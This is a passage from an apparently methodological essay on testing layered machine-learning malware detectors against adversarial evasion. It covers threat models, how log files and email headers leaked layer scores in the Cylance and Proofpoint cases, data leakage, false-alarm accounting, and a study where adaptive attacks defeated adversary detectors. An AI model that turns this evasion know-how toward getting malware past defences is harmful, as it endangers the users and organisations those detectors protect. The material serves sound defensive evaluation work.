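The last row gives the table a claim that an experiment can refute. If 8% of the programs get through under these conditions, the claim is false. An attack that needs 50,000 submissions would still be worth knowing about but would not refute the claim, because Fernlock's vendor promised nothing about such an attacker. Carlini and colleagues ask people who attack published defences to respect the stated limits for the same reason. Because the limit is stated, a reader who thinks 1,000 submissions is too few can dispute it separately from the result.

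Some entries are judgement calls. The vendor might say that nobody outside the company knows how it trained *g*, but the evaluator would normally assume the attacker knows, for the same reasons Kerckhoffs distrusted secret designs. It is more reasonable to treat the parameters as secret, because *g* runs only in the cloud. If the vendor later moved *g* onto the device, that row would have to change and the old test results would no longer cover the product.

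### One verdict, four internal states

Settings A and B differ only in feedback. To show how much this matters, the example below omits the signatures and assumes that both *f* and *g* examine every program. Each outputs yes or no, so there are four possible internal states. The counts extend the invented test from the first section, in which the detector caught 900 of 1,000 altered malicious files in conservative mode.

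| *f* raises an alarm | *g* raises an alarm | Combined output | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Allowed | 100 |
| Yes | No | Blocked | 400 |
| No | Yes | Blocked | 300 |
| Yes | Yes | Blocked | 200 |

With combined output, the last three rows look the same. An attacker who submits a file and gets "blocked" can't tell whether the classifier, the adversary detector or both caught it. With separate access, the attacker can tell all four rows apart.

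Shannon entropy measures how much information one answer gives the attacker on average. If the states have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, it equals −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ* bits. For the counts in the table, separate access gives about 1.85 bits per file and the combined verdict about 0.47, roughly a quarter as much. The gap tends to matter most at the beginning of an attack, when nearly every answer is "blocked" and the combined verdict gives almost no information. Adding layers widens the gap, because *n* yes-or-no layers have 2ⁿ states and a rule that blocks on any alarm gives the same answer for all but one of them.

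How much an evaluator can learn from a failed attack depends on whether the attacker sees each layer's verdict or only the combined one. Suppose an alteration gets a file past *f* but sets off *g*. An attacker who sees both verdicts knows that the alteration worked against *f*. With only the combined verdict, the same alteration looks no better than one that achieved nothing, so the attacker may well discard it. If 1,000 attempts then fail, the evaluator can't tell from the verdicts whether the layers are strong or the attack had too little information to find a weakness that exists. The evaluator also can't tell whether *g* contributed anything, because *f* might have blocked every file by itself.

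Between the two kinds of access there are others, and a threat model should state exactly which one it means:

- In deferred mode, a product might show the customer a third answer, such as "sent for analysis", when *f* finds a file benign and *g* flags it. This reveals one of the three hidden states. The change of mode therefore gives an attacker more information, unless the product conceals it.
- A pipeline that stops at the first alarm may record which layer raised it. If *f* runs first, the record doesn't show what *g* would have answered about a file that *f* blocked. Someone who can run *g* alone can find out.
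- A layer may return a score instead of yes or no, which also shows whether a file came close to the threshold.

An attacker who knows one layer can also learn more from the combined output. Fernlock's attacker has a copy of *f*. If the copy classifies a file as benign, no signature matches and Fernlock still blocks the file, then *g* must have flagged it. The attacker still can't distinguish the second and fourth rows of the table, but can distinguish all the others. So although Fernlock shows its customers one verdict, an attacker who has studied the software on the device already has most of the information that setting B provides.

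### The argument for testing with separate access

Many products show customers only a single verdict. The main argument for showing the test attacker more is that extra information can't weaken the best possible attack, because an attacker can always ignore it.

An attacker with separate access to each layer's answers (setting B) can run any attack that uses only the combined verdict (setting A) by ignoring the individual answers. Setting B also allows attacks that A does not. If *S*_A and *S*_B are the highest success rates that any attack could achieve in each setting, then *S*_B ≥ *S*_A.

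The inequality requires the same test files, permitted changes and budget in both settings, and the budget is easy to get wrong. The argument holds if a submission in setting B returns both layers' answers and counts as one attempt. But if the evaluator counts each layer's answer as a separate attempt, 1,000 attempts in setting B allow only 500 submissions to a two-layer system. An attacker repeating a 1,000-submission attack from setting A would run out of attempts halfway through.

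*S*_A and *S*_B describe the best attacks that could exist, but in practice an evaluator has only the attacks that somebody has built, and these can do worse with more information. *SoK* (Suya, 2023) reviewed black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by the detail of the feedback, the ability to query the target, and the quality and quantity of other data available to the attacker. Even an improved attack that received confidence scores for the model's top few answers did worse than attacks that received only the label. The scores included everything in the label, so the shortfall came from the attacks for that setting, which researchers had put less work into.

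The evaluator should therefore run attacks in both settings and use the strongest result as the estimate of what an informed attacker can do. For example, if at equal budget the attack with separate access gets 50 of 200 malicious test files past the product (25%) and the attack with combined output gets 30 past it (15%), the estimate is 25%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend going further and taking the best attack for each individual file. If 12 of the 30 files got through only in the combined-output attack, then 62 of the 200 files, or 31%, evaded the product in at least one setting. The attacker gets two budgets per file under this count, so the evaluator has to state this next to the figure. An attacker with separate access could have got all 12 files through by copying the combined-output attack, so the separate-access attack could be improved. Carlini and colleagues suggest examining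 such files to see what they have in common.

### Does this exaggerate the danger?

A vendor could object that the 25% describes an attacker who doesn't exist. If everyone outside the company sees only one verdict, the relevant figure is 15%, and publishing the higher one could scare customers away from a product that protects them well. This objection has some support in the literature. Ponte and colleagues call full access "potentially unrealistic", although they, like NIST, defend it as a worst case. Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's purpose should shape its method, and that a spam filter whose attackers have no direct access to the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car being tested for worst-case performance.

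The objection is a good reason not to publish the separate-access figure alone, but publishing both figures answers most of it. As with tests run with and without knowledge of the design, one figure applies to attackers with today's access and the other applies after a leak. The difference between them is roughly what the vendor gains by hiding the layers.

Both figures can matter to a decision. Imagine that a company is choosing between two pipelines with equal false-positive rates:

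| Pipeline | Attack success, combined output | Attack success, separate access |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 40% |
| Second | 12% | 15% |

The first detector is better while its layers stay hidden and much worse afterwards. Readers need both columns to see its present advantage and its risk. The choice depends on how likely the layers are to stay hidden. Even the 5% may be too low, since it comes from the attacks the evaluator happened to try.

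Vendors don't always know what their products reveal. Two incidents from 2019 show how an assumption about access can turn out to be wrong.

### Cylance's logs

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance that used a neural network to classify programs. On 18 July 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, announced a way to make it accept malware.

According to the case record in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the product had a detailed logging option. The logs showed how the product scored files and combined its models, including a second model that could overrule the main one. An evaluator who assumed that outsiders could see only a verdict would have been wrong about anyone who had the software and turned on the logs.

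The parties disagreed about how serious the bypass was. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019, VU#489481) gives a reported success rate of about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. In either case, the note considered the effort low for an attacker. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. SecurityWeek reported that the company had downplayed the impact.

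By 21 July BlackBerry had fixed the scoring in its cloud and promised new software for customers' devices within days. It added checks for tampering to the component that extracts features, changed the model to detect when certain features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. BlackBerry didn't mention the logs in its announcement. All three changes were meant to make the detector harder to fool, which would help even against an attacker who could still see inside it.

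The vendor considered the flaw fully fixed, but the CERT Coordination Center thought the remaining features almost certainly left room for manipulation. It expected the patch to stop the published technique and make similar ones harder to find, but still advised customers to keep other layers of protection, such as scanning on mail servers.

BlackBerry then asked an independent laboratory, SE Labs, to test the updated product with the original technique and some additional ones. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every altered file. This is decent evidence that the fix worked against those techniques, but the announcement doesn't give the number of files or the false-positive rate, so it is hard to tell what more the result shows.

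### Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint's email filtering service for companies wrote scores from its spam model into message headers, the lines of technical information that travel with an email. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, the official entry for the flaw, covers versions up to 8 September 2019. It warns that outsiders could use the scores to copy the model and learn from the copy how to get better scores.

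Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the vulnerability's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The model detected spam and played no part in detecting malware. The exposed number was an interim score that the product didn't use directly to block anything. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of customers used a second engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient.

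These points about the damage are fair, and they make the incident weaker evidence about malware detectors than the Cylance case. But the interim score revealed how one component scored a message, whether or not it decided the final verdict. A combined-output threat model assumes that outsiders can't see internal results like this.

Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail to nonexistent addresses, so that other mail servers would not send back bounce messages containing the scores. Customers could also remove the header without making the filter less effective. The company left this optional because customers used the header to see scoring results in their other systems. Cylance presumably provided its logs for a similar reason, since administrators need to find out why a product blocked something.

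Before choosing the feedback entry in the threat model, an evaluator can look for such channels by turning on every diagnostic option a customer can reach and recording what the product writes to its logs, alerts and message headers. If any of it identifies a layer or shows a score, the attacker already has better access than combined output. The vendor can remove this information or make it less precise, as MITRE ATLAS suggests for model outputs in general, but the threat model has to include the information until the vendor does so.

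## Fixing the data, the false-alarm rate and the check that malware still works

Fernlock's vendor claims that at most 5% of altered malicious programs get past it. A product that blocked every program would also meet that claim. The threat model defines what the attacker may do, but the result also depends on which files the evaluator tests, how many false alarms the pipeline raises, and which altered files count as working malware. The evaluator should fix these three things before running any attack, because it is too easy to make flattering choices after seeing the results.

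Mistakes at this stage are common. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They found that unrepresentative data was at least partly a problem in 90% of the papers, and that 73% had some "data snooping", where a model benefits from information it wouldn't have in real use.

### Training on the past

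Splitting a collection at random is the simplest way to get test files, but it usually puts some members of every malware family (a group of programs derived from the same code) in the training set. In real use, new families keep appearing, and a detector has to handle them without having seen any examples.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured how detectors' scores change when they are tested on apps newer than those they were trained on. It used 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. The scores are F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). Drebin, a well-known classifier, scored 0.85 when the training and test apps came from the same mix of years, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years.

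Some of this drop has other causes. The time-ordered version had less training data and went four years without retraining, which no sensible vendor would allow. The 0.47 is therefore probably too low for a well-maintained product. The 0.85 is still more misleading, because it came from a detector trained on future malware, which no user could have had.

Kan and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

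- every training file must be older than every test file;
- in each test period, the malicious and benign files must come from the same time window;
- the share of malware in the test must be close to its share in the wild.

If the time-window rule is broken and the malware is older than the benign apps, the model can separate them by looking for Android functions that didn't exist when the malware was written. Breaking the rule doesn't always inflate the detector's score. Drebin's score fell to 0.30 when the malicious and benign apps came from different periods.

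An unrealistic share of malware in the test data usually inflates a detector's score. A version of Drebin trained mostly on malware scored 0.39 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were. It caught about the same share of the malware in both tests, but the second test had far fewer benign apps to raise false alarms on. The realistic share differs between platforms. For Windows, *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) plans for a range of ratios that includes one malicious file to 55 benign ones, which is close to the ratio reported for company computers.

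In a layered pipeline, the evaluator also has to check the dates of the signatures. Ponte and colleagues trained OBELISK's models on files from January 2022 and tested them on malware from April 2022, as the first rule requires. But they collected the signatures in April 2025, so analysts could have written some of them after seeing the test malware. The signature layer may therefore look better than it would have in 2022. This matters little when comparing versions of OBELISK, which all use the same signatures, but it would bias a comparison against a system without them.

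*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) recommends dating Android apps by when an app store published them, because attackers can easily change an app's creation date and old malware often circulates again years later. Chow and colleagues also found that results depend on which years the evaluator picks. On one dataset, the detector MalScan scored between 0.42 and 0.83 in the year after training, depending on the training year. It beat Drebin in one of the four splits and lost in the other three. They therefore want evaluators to repeat the test over several periods and report the average and the spread.

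Evaluators have a good reason to break the time rule when they are studying an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately split their Android apps at random. With a time-ordered split, they couldn't have told whether an altered file evaded the classifier because of the alteration or because malware had changed over time. A random split is also harder for the attacker, since the classifier does better on files that resemble its training data. An evaluator who needs a realistic result can keep the time order and also run the unaltered malware through the pipeline. The unaltered files that the pipeline misses show how much of the evasion is due to changes in malware over time.

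### Copies on both sides of the split

Splitting the data by date can still put near-identical programs in both the training and test sets, because attackers release similar versions of a program over long periods. Researchers usually remove duplicates by file hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate and version number therefore have different hashes, but a model that reads only the code gets the same input from both.

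In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) looked for such copies in ten collections of malware converted into images. The creators of one collection, MalNet-Tiny, had already removed duplicates by file hash, but 14.9% of its test images were still pixel-for-pixel identical to a training image. When Larson and Leach removed duplicates and near-duplicates by content, a classifier's accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points. The smaller training set doesn't seem to explain this, because padding a training set with more copies of its own images did not improve accuracy.

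Most of these classifiers identify a malicious program's family or type, so the drop in accuracy from removing near-duplicates could be different for detectors. The drop also depends on the model's input. In the MOTIF collection, 19.7% of the images were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. Only 2.2% of the feature lists taken from the same programs were near-duplicates, and removing them didn't lower accuracy.

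The layers of a pipeline also read the same file in different forms, so the evaluator has to check for duplicates in each layer's input. Ponte and colleagues removed duplicate files from OBELISK's training data, but only 67,611 of the 78,084 usable emulator reports from the remaining files were distinct. Some of the repeated reports came from variants of the same malware and others from the emulator's limitations.

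The training set for an adversary detector *g* may contain altered versions of malicious files. If the test set contains other altered versions of the same originals, *g* may detect them from features of the originals rather than signs of alteration. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping each original and all its variants on the same side of the split.

### Benign files that users actually run

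If malware and benign software are collected from different places, a model can learn to tell the places apart. Arp and colleagues tested this on the detector Drebin with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. Drebin detected 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when the malware also came from Google Play. The web address of Google Play was among the features Drebin relied on most to recognise benign apps.

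In a more extreme version, Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on benign apps from Google Play and malware from other stores. It scored 0.90 on test apps collected in the same way. When they swapped the sources of the test apps, so that the benign ones came from other stores and the malware from Google Play, the score fell to 0.08. When all the apps came from Google Play, it was 0.78. The drop to 0.08 shows that the classifier had mostly learned where apps came from, but it isn't a forecast, because no real group of users has apps distributed like that.

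For a Windows product, the benign test files should resemble what its customers install. Windows system files are easy to get, but they poorly represent the games, printer drivers and small in-house tools that people also run. Ponte and colleagues used system files only for training and added 9,809 programs from Chocolatey, a public repository of Windows software, to the test. This made the benign set more varied, but they collected those programs in 2024, two years after the test malware.

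Discarding files with uncertain labels can also make the test set unrealistically easy. Researchers often label files using VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with dozens of antivirus engines. Kan and colleagues call an app benign if no engine flags it and malicious if at least four do, and they discard apps flagged by one to three. Arp and colleagues say that evaluators must not remove files with uncertain labels from the test set, because a product will have to classify such files in real use.

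Discarding apps that only a few antivirus engines flag probably makes false-positive rates look too low. Another detector might also flag the legitimate apps that one or two engines wrongly flag, but those apps never enter the test. Discarding them also removes malware that is hard to recognise. Chow and colleagues found that requiring four detections excludes over 56% of the flagged apps in a large public collection. They recommend requiring two, which keeps more of the difficult malware but still leaves out apps that only one engine flags.

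### One false-alarm rate for the whole pipeline

Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of benign files, an adversary detector wrongly flags 5%, and either one can block a file. The total false-positive rate is

P(*f* or *g*) = P(*f*) + P(*g*) − P(both).

If the two layers never flag the same benign file, the total false-alarm rate is 6%. If *g* flags every benign file that *f* flags, the total is 5%. So the pipeline raises between 50,000 and 60,000 false alarms per million benign files. With more layers, the total rate is between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates.

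If the layers' false alarms were independent, the total false-alarm rate would be 5.95%. But some legitimate software is unusual enough to trigger several layers, so the evaluator can't assume independence. The only reliable way to measure the total rate is to run the whole pipeline on the benign files and count each blocked file once.

As with SLIFER, a fair comparison between the pipeline and the classifier alone needs similar false-positive rates. The evaluator should first lower the threshold of *f* until *f* alone flags as many benign files as the pipeline does. Any advantage the pipeline still has is better evidence that *g* is useful. Alternatively, the evaluator can limit the pipeline's total false-positive rate. If two layers are each set to flag 0.5% of benign files, together they can't flag more than 1% of the benign files used to set them.

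Those files must not be the test files. Arp and colleagues list tuning a threshold on the test set as a separate mistake, since nobody running a real product can tune it on future files. Even a properly chosen threshold can produce more false alarms than intended on later files. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a Windows detector trained on the first three months of a 14-month collection, with a threshold meant to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In two of the later months, the actual rates were 0.35% and 0.62%.

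ROC-AUC, a common summary measure of how well a model ranks malicious files above benign ones across all thresholds, never fell below 0.9986, even though false alarms rose sixfold. Monthly retraining kept the false-alarm rate below 0.2% in every month except one, when it was 0.34%.

The evaluator should therefore report the false-alarm rate measured on the test files as well as the intended rate, preferably month by month. Measuring low rates also requires many benign files. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector would raise about ten false alarms on 10,000 benign files, and chance alone could easily make that six or fifteen.

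Attack results also depend on the threshold, because a strict threshold may catch a file that evades a lenient one. For this reason, Li and colleagues ran their attack on real programs at three false-positive rates in their 2026 study of Windows detectors. An attack success rate means little without the pipeline's false-positive rate at the same settings.

### Does the altered file still work?

Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on a valid altered file, one of which is that it must keep the original's behaviour. Evaluators have checked this in very different ways. In an attack on PDF files, they used a sandbox to confirm that the malicious network activity remained. In one Windows attack, they argued that the added bytes couldn't affect the program, and in another they compared the program's calls to the operating system before and after the change.

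The design of an alteration can show that everything the malware does will still work, provided the alteration tool has no bugs. Running the altered file can reveal such bugs, but only in the parts of the program that run. Pierazzi and colleagues designed their changes so that the added code would never run, and they also installed and started the altered apps in an emulator. They describe the emulator step as a smoke test, a quick check for serious damage, because it could not explore every path through an app.

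An evaluator can check behaviour more closely by running the original in an isolated sandbox and recording what it does, such as the files it encrypts and the connections it attempts. The evaluator then restores the sandbox to its starting state, runs the altered version and compares the records. Running the original twice shows how much the record varies between runs of the same file. Sometimes the original does nothing harmful in the sandbox, perhaps because it detects the sandbox or because a server it needs has gone offline. An altered version that also does nothing harmful would then pass the comparison even if the alteration had broken it, so the evaluator should report such files separately as unverified.

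Skipping this check can greatly exaggerate an attack's success rate. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 altered files get through a pipeline, but 150 of those no longer work. The success rate is then 25%, not 40%. *StratDef* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that altered malware doesn't always work. The exaggeration can be worse when the pipeline includes dynamic analysis. A program that crashes as soon as it starts shows no harmful behaviour, so the dynamic layer may well label it benign. An attack that keeps whatever gets through will then tend to collect broken files.

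Failed alterations also affect the count. Pierazzi and colleagues reported a success rate of 100% against both Drebin and a hardened version of it, but this covers only alterations that their software completed without an error. If failures count as unsuccessful attacks, the picture changes:

| Attack setting | Success against Drebin | Success against the hardened version |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once the app counts as benign | 89.5% | 80.4% |
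| Continue until it scores as clearly benign | 85% | 73.3% |

The researchers blame bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could presumably fix. That is a fair reason to report the 100%, since they wanted to find out whether such attacks are feasible. The table is a better measure of how often this particular attack produces a usable file, and it also shows a difference between the two classifiers that can't be seen in the 100% figure.

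They also attacked only malware that the classifier had detected in its original form. This makes sense because an attacker has no need to alter a file that already gets through. But Drebin had missed about 10% of the test malware before any attack, and the hardened version about 31%. A reader who sees only the attack results could easily overlook this increase.

### Files that crash a layer

A layer may also fail on a file that works perfectly well on a real computer. Suppose that an evaluator tests 1,000 altered malicious files, all of which still work, and 10,000 benign ones. The pipeline flags 600 of the malicious files, allows 300 and crashes on 100. It flags 100 of the benign files, allows 9,400 and crashes on 500. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the crashes:

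| Treatment of crashes | Attack success rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as malicious | 30% | 6% |
| Count as benign | 40% | 1% |
| Exclude | 33% | 1.1% |

A vendor could mislead readers by counting crashes as malicious when reporting attacks and as benign when reporting false alarms. The vendor would then report 30% for attacks and 1% for false alarms, although no single version of the product could achieve both.

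In their OBELISK tests, Ponte and colleagues excluded files that a layer failed to process. They wanted to compare designs, and labelling those files malicious or benign would have distorted the false-positive or detection rate. The emulator failed on about 22% of the training files. Excluding failures is reasonable for comparing designs but not for judging a product's security. If the product allows files that crash a layer, an attacker can get malware past it by causing a crash, and a test that excludes those files won't show this.

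For a security test, the evaluator should score each file by what the product actually does with it. The behaviour check keeps this from inflating the result, because a file that the alteration broke won't count as an evasion even if it crashes a layer. It also helps to report how many files each layer fails on, separately for original and altered malware. If a layer fails on 5% of the originals and 15% of the altered versions, the attack is probably causing some of the failures.

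### Handling and publishing the files

An evaluation of this kind leaves the evaluator with working malware that evades a detector. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends Rossow and colleagues' older practices for malware experiments, which cover building the dataset correctly, handling benign software properly, and being open about what the researchers executed.

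Researchers differ on how much to release. Pierazzi and colleagues keep their code and data in a private repository, and other researchers have to request access. Ponte and colleagues released OBELISK and their attacks publicly. Pierazzi and colleagues had developed a new attack, while Ponte and colleagues used established ones for which public tools already existed, so their release probably gave attackers less help.

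An evaluator can let others check much of a result without releasing evasive malware. Larson and Leach published their audit code, their cleaned training and test splits, and the results of each run. An evaluator testing a pipeline could similarly publish the hashes and dates of the original files, the thresholds, and the verdict on each file. Other researchers could then look for duplicates or recalculate the false-positive rate, but they would need controlled access to the altered files to repeat the behaviour checks.

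If the target is a product in use, its vendor also needs time to fix what the evaluator finds, as Google had in the Gmail study. An outside evaluator can agree a publication date with the vendor before the test begins, so that neither side can change it because of the results.

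## Testing a detector added on top of a classifier

After fixing the data, the false-alarm limit and the behaviour check, the evaluator can find out whether an adversary detector *g* is worth adding to a classifier *f*. A single attack on the finished product can't settle this, because *f* might have stopped every blocked file by itself. Four tests on the same files separate the contributions of *f* and *g*:

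| Test | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *f* alone, on clean and altered files | – | The starting point, and whether the attack works at all |
| 2. *f* and *g* together, on clean files | Test 1, clean files | The false alarms and extra detections that *g* adds |
| 3. *f* and *g* together, oblivious attack | Test 1, altered files | What *g* catches when the attacker ignores it |
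| 4. *f* and *g* together, adaptive attack | Test 3 | How much of that protection depends on the attacker's ignorance |

"Clean" here means unaltered, so the clean files include ordinary malware. Comparing test 4 with test 1 shows how much *g* helps against an informed attacker, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. These comparisons assume that *f* is the same model throughout. Some adversary detectors come with a retrained classifier, and the evaluator has to run test 1 on that classifier too, to avoid attributing the effect of the retraining to *g*.

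Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran all four kinds of test on Android malware detectors. Their study is a good example because one detector did extremely well in test 3 but badly in test 4.

### The apps and the defences

The apps come from a collection that Wu, Li and colleagues (2019) published with their detector in *MalScan*. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report that it contains 11,583 malicious and 11,613 benign apps, dating from 2011 to 2018. They randomly split the apps into 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. They represent each app as a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, which leaves out properties that an attacker can change very easily, such as the package name.

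The plain classifier, called DNN, is an ordinary deep neural network. Five defences add an adversary detector to a network of this kind:

- **KDE** (kernel density estimation) looks at the activity in the network's last hidden layer and flags files that produce unusual activity.
- **DLA** (dense layer analysis) looks at the activity in all the main layers and has learned how altered files differ from normal ones.
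- **DNN+** gives the classifier an extra possible answer, meaning "altered".
- **ICNN** (input convex neural network) is a separate network that reads the same 10,000 features as the classifier.
- **PAD-SMA** uses the ICNN detector, but trains both it and the classifier on files altered to fool the two together. It is the defence that Li and colleagues proposed in the PAD paper.

The remaining two, AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA, have no adversary detector and rely on adversarial training alone. AT-rFGSM is trained against one kind of attack and AT-MaxMA against a mixture. They can be used to test whether a second model achieves anything that better training of the first would not.

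The researchers set each adversary detector's threshold τ to flag 5% of the validation files. The results below are for conservative mode unless stated otherwise.

### The classifier alone

On unmodified files, the plain classifier missed 2.13% of the malware and wrongly flagged 3.13% of the benign apps. Under attack, it missed every malicious test file, and at least half of those files evaded it with changes to four or fewer of the 10,000 features.

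The result shows that the classifier needs additional protection and that the attack is strong enough to be useful in the later tests. If the attack had fooled the undefended classifier only 60% of the time, a low success rate against *f* and *g* together could have been due to a weak attack.

### What the detector costs on clean files

| Defence | Malware missed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
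| DNN (plain classifier) | 2.13% | 3.13% |
| KDE | 2.13% | 5.53% |
| DLA | 1.39% | 4.28% |
| DNN+ | 1.45% | 6.22% |
| ICNN | 2.00% | 10.63% |
| PAD-SMA | 0.81% | 10.43% |
| AT-rFGSM | 1.13% | 6.45% |
| AT-MaxMA | 0.77% | 9.61% |

KDE and ICNN leave the plain classifier unchanged, so any difference from the first row is due to the adversary detector. ICNN's detector flagged another 7.5% of the benign apps and reduced the share of missed malware by 0.13 percentage points. On a million benign apps, ICNN would raise about 106,000 false alarms, compared with 31,000 for the plain classifier. That is too large an increase for such a small gain on ordinary malware, so ICNN is worth adding only if it improves detection enough in the attack tests.

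ICNN's threshold was meant to flag 5% of all files, and about half of the files used to set it were malware. Most of the files ICNN flagged were benign, so it could flag 7.5% of benign apps and still meet the 5% limit overall. An evaluator who cares about false alarms should set the threshold on benign files only.

PAD-SMA has a similar false-positive rate for a different reason. In the original paper, also on the MalScan apps, Li and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 2.73% for the plain classifier and 8.58% for PAD-SMA's retrained classifier before the adversary detector was applied. The retraining therefore probably causes most of PAD-SMA's false alarms. When they pushed the training further on another set of apps, they found the same trade-off, with detection of one difficult attack rising from 74% to 85% while the F1 score on clean files fell from about 90% to 78%.

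These rates are high for the field. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android competition that scored a detector's robustness only if it wrongly flagged at most 1% of benign apps. Every row of the table, including the plain classifier, is above that limit, although the figures aren't directly comparable because the competition used different apps.

An evaluator who doesn't test an adversary detector on benign programs can badly misjudge it. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote two simple rules for recognising Windows malware altered by their own attack, MalGuise, and tested them on 15,000 altered files that had already evaded a classifier. One rule caught 96.91% of these files but also flagged 52.16% of 15,000 benign programs. Requiring both rules to match cut the false-positive rate to 2.95% but reduced detection to 67.75%. Ling and colleagues knew exactly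 how the attack worked when they wrote the rules, so most defenders would probably do worse.

### An attacker who ignores the detector

Both attackers know everything about *f*, and the adaptive one also knows everything about *g*. The adaptive attack's objective combines the two models' scores, so that a file counts as a success only if it gets past both. The table gives the attack success rates with no limit on the number of changed features:

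| Defence | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| KDE | 91.75% | 100% |
| DLA | 94.17% | 100% |
| DNN+ | 61.37% | 100% |
| ICNN | 97.91% | 100% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 94.56% |

Surprisingly, three of the five detectors caught fewer than one in ten altered files even though the attacker made no attempt to avoid them.

The probable explanation is that these detectors learned to recognise much larger changes. Li and colleagues trained ICNN to tell ordinary feature lists from copies in which they had set at least half the features, chosen at random, to 1. A file with four changed features looks very different from those copies. DLA and DNN+ learned from an attack that also alters files heavily. KDE doesn't learn from altered files, but it relies on them producing activity far from normal, which a small change may not do.

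In the original PAD paper, the KDE defence detected 98% of the malware from one oblivious attack that made large changes, but only 6% from another that stopped as soon as a file fooled the classifier. Neither attacker knew about *g*. An evaluator who had tried only the first attack would have concluded that KDE worked very well. An oblivious test therefore needs at least one attack that changes each file as little as possible.

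PAD-SMA is the exception. All the altered files fooled its classifier, but its adversary detector caught 96.68% of them, leaving an attack success rate of 3.32%. PAD-SMA and ICNN have the same type of adversary detector, so the difference in their results must come from the adversarial training. A vendor who stopped testing here could truthfully report that the detector stops nearly all altered malware.

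### An attacker who targets both models

Attacks on PAD-SMA succeeded for 3.32% of the 3,104 malicious test files (about 103) in the oblivious test and 94.56% (about 2,935) in the adaptive test. Almost all of the protection in the oblivious test depended on the attacker not knowing about the adversary detector.

The other four detectors stopped no attacks. They might still have been useful if they had forced the attacker to make many more changes, since each change risks breaking the malware. To check this, the study counted only successes with at most ten changed features. By that measure, the attack succeeded 94.75% of the time against the plain classifier, 93.07% against KDE, 91.20% against DLA, 94.75% against ICNN and 97.45% against DNN+, which did slightly worse than the plain classifier. Detectors of altered images had failed in much the same way years earlier.

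PAD-SMA increased the number of features the attacker had to change, from a median of four per successful attack on the plain classifier to 13. The attack succeeded 36.34% of the time when limited to ten changed features and 89.79% of the time when limited to 50. The practical benefit depends on how hard it is to change 13 features of a real app without breaking it. Changing 50 would be a more serious obstacle for some apps, but the figures don't show which.

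The oblivious test partly separates the effect of *g* from that of the retrained classifier. In that test, the attack targeted PAD-SMA's classifier alone and fooled it with every file, so the success rate without *g* would have been 100%. With *g*, and an attacker who knows about it, the rate was 94.56%. The adversary detector therefore lowers an informed attacker's success rate by about five percentage points when the attacker can change as many features as necessary. The reduction may be larger when the number of changes is limited, but finding out would require attacking the retrained classifier alone under the same limits.

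### Why the original results looked so much better

Li and colleagues had tested PAD-SMA against 15 adaptive attacks that used gradients, meaning the attacker calculated from the models' parameters which features to change. The most successful attack evaded it 16.55% of the time on the MalScan apps, compared with 94.56% in the newer study.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi designed a new attack for features that can only be 0 or 1. Most gradient attacks treat features as continuous, so they may change a feature by 0.3. Rounding the changed value to 0 or 1 can undo the attack.

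The new attack explains only part of the gap. The researchers also reran some older kinds of attack with up to 10,000 search steps, settings tuned to each defence and a better way of rounding. One kind succeeded 4.1% of the time in the original paper, where it ran for 200 steps, and 79.9% of the time in the new study. The two papers' copies of PAD-SMA gave slightly different results on clean files, so they probably weren't the same trained model, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 76 percentage points. Most of the original result seems to have come from using attacks that were too weak.

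The PAD paper has a theoretical argument that extra steps shouldn't help. An adaptive attacker looks for an altered feature list *x* that maximises

J(*x*) = F(*x*) − λψ(*x*),

where F measures how badly the classifier gets the malware wrong, ψ is the adversary detector's score and λ sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues chose a detector that could make J concave, which means that it has the shape of a single hill. A search that always goes uphill can't then get stuck on a minor peak. Training against such a search should expose the models to nearly the strongest attack there is, and a longer search should find little that is new.

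This argument has a few gaps. J is concave only under certain conditions, and when Li and colleagues measured its shape on the MalScan apps they found that it still curved upwards in some directions. The guarantee is also very weak for a model with this many features. It says that after *T* steps, the share of the possible improvement in J that the search has yet to find is at most

exp(−*rT*/*d*),

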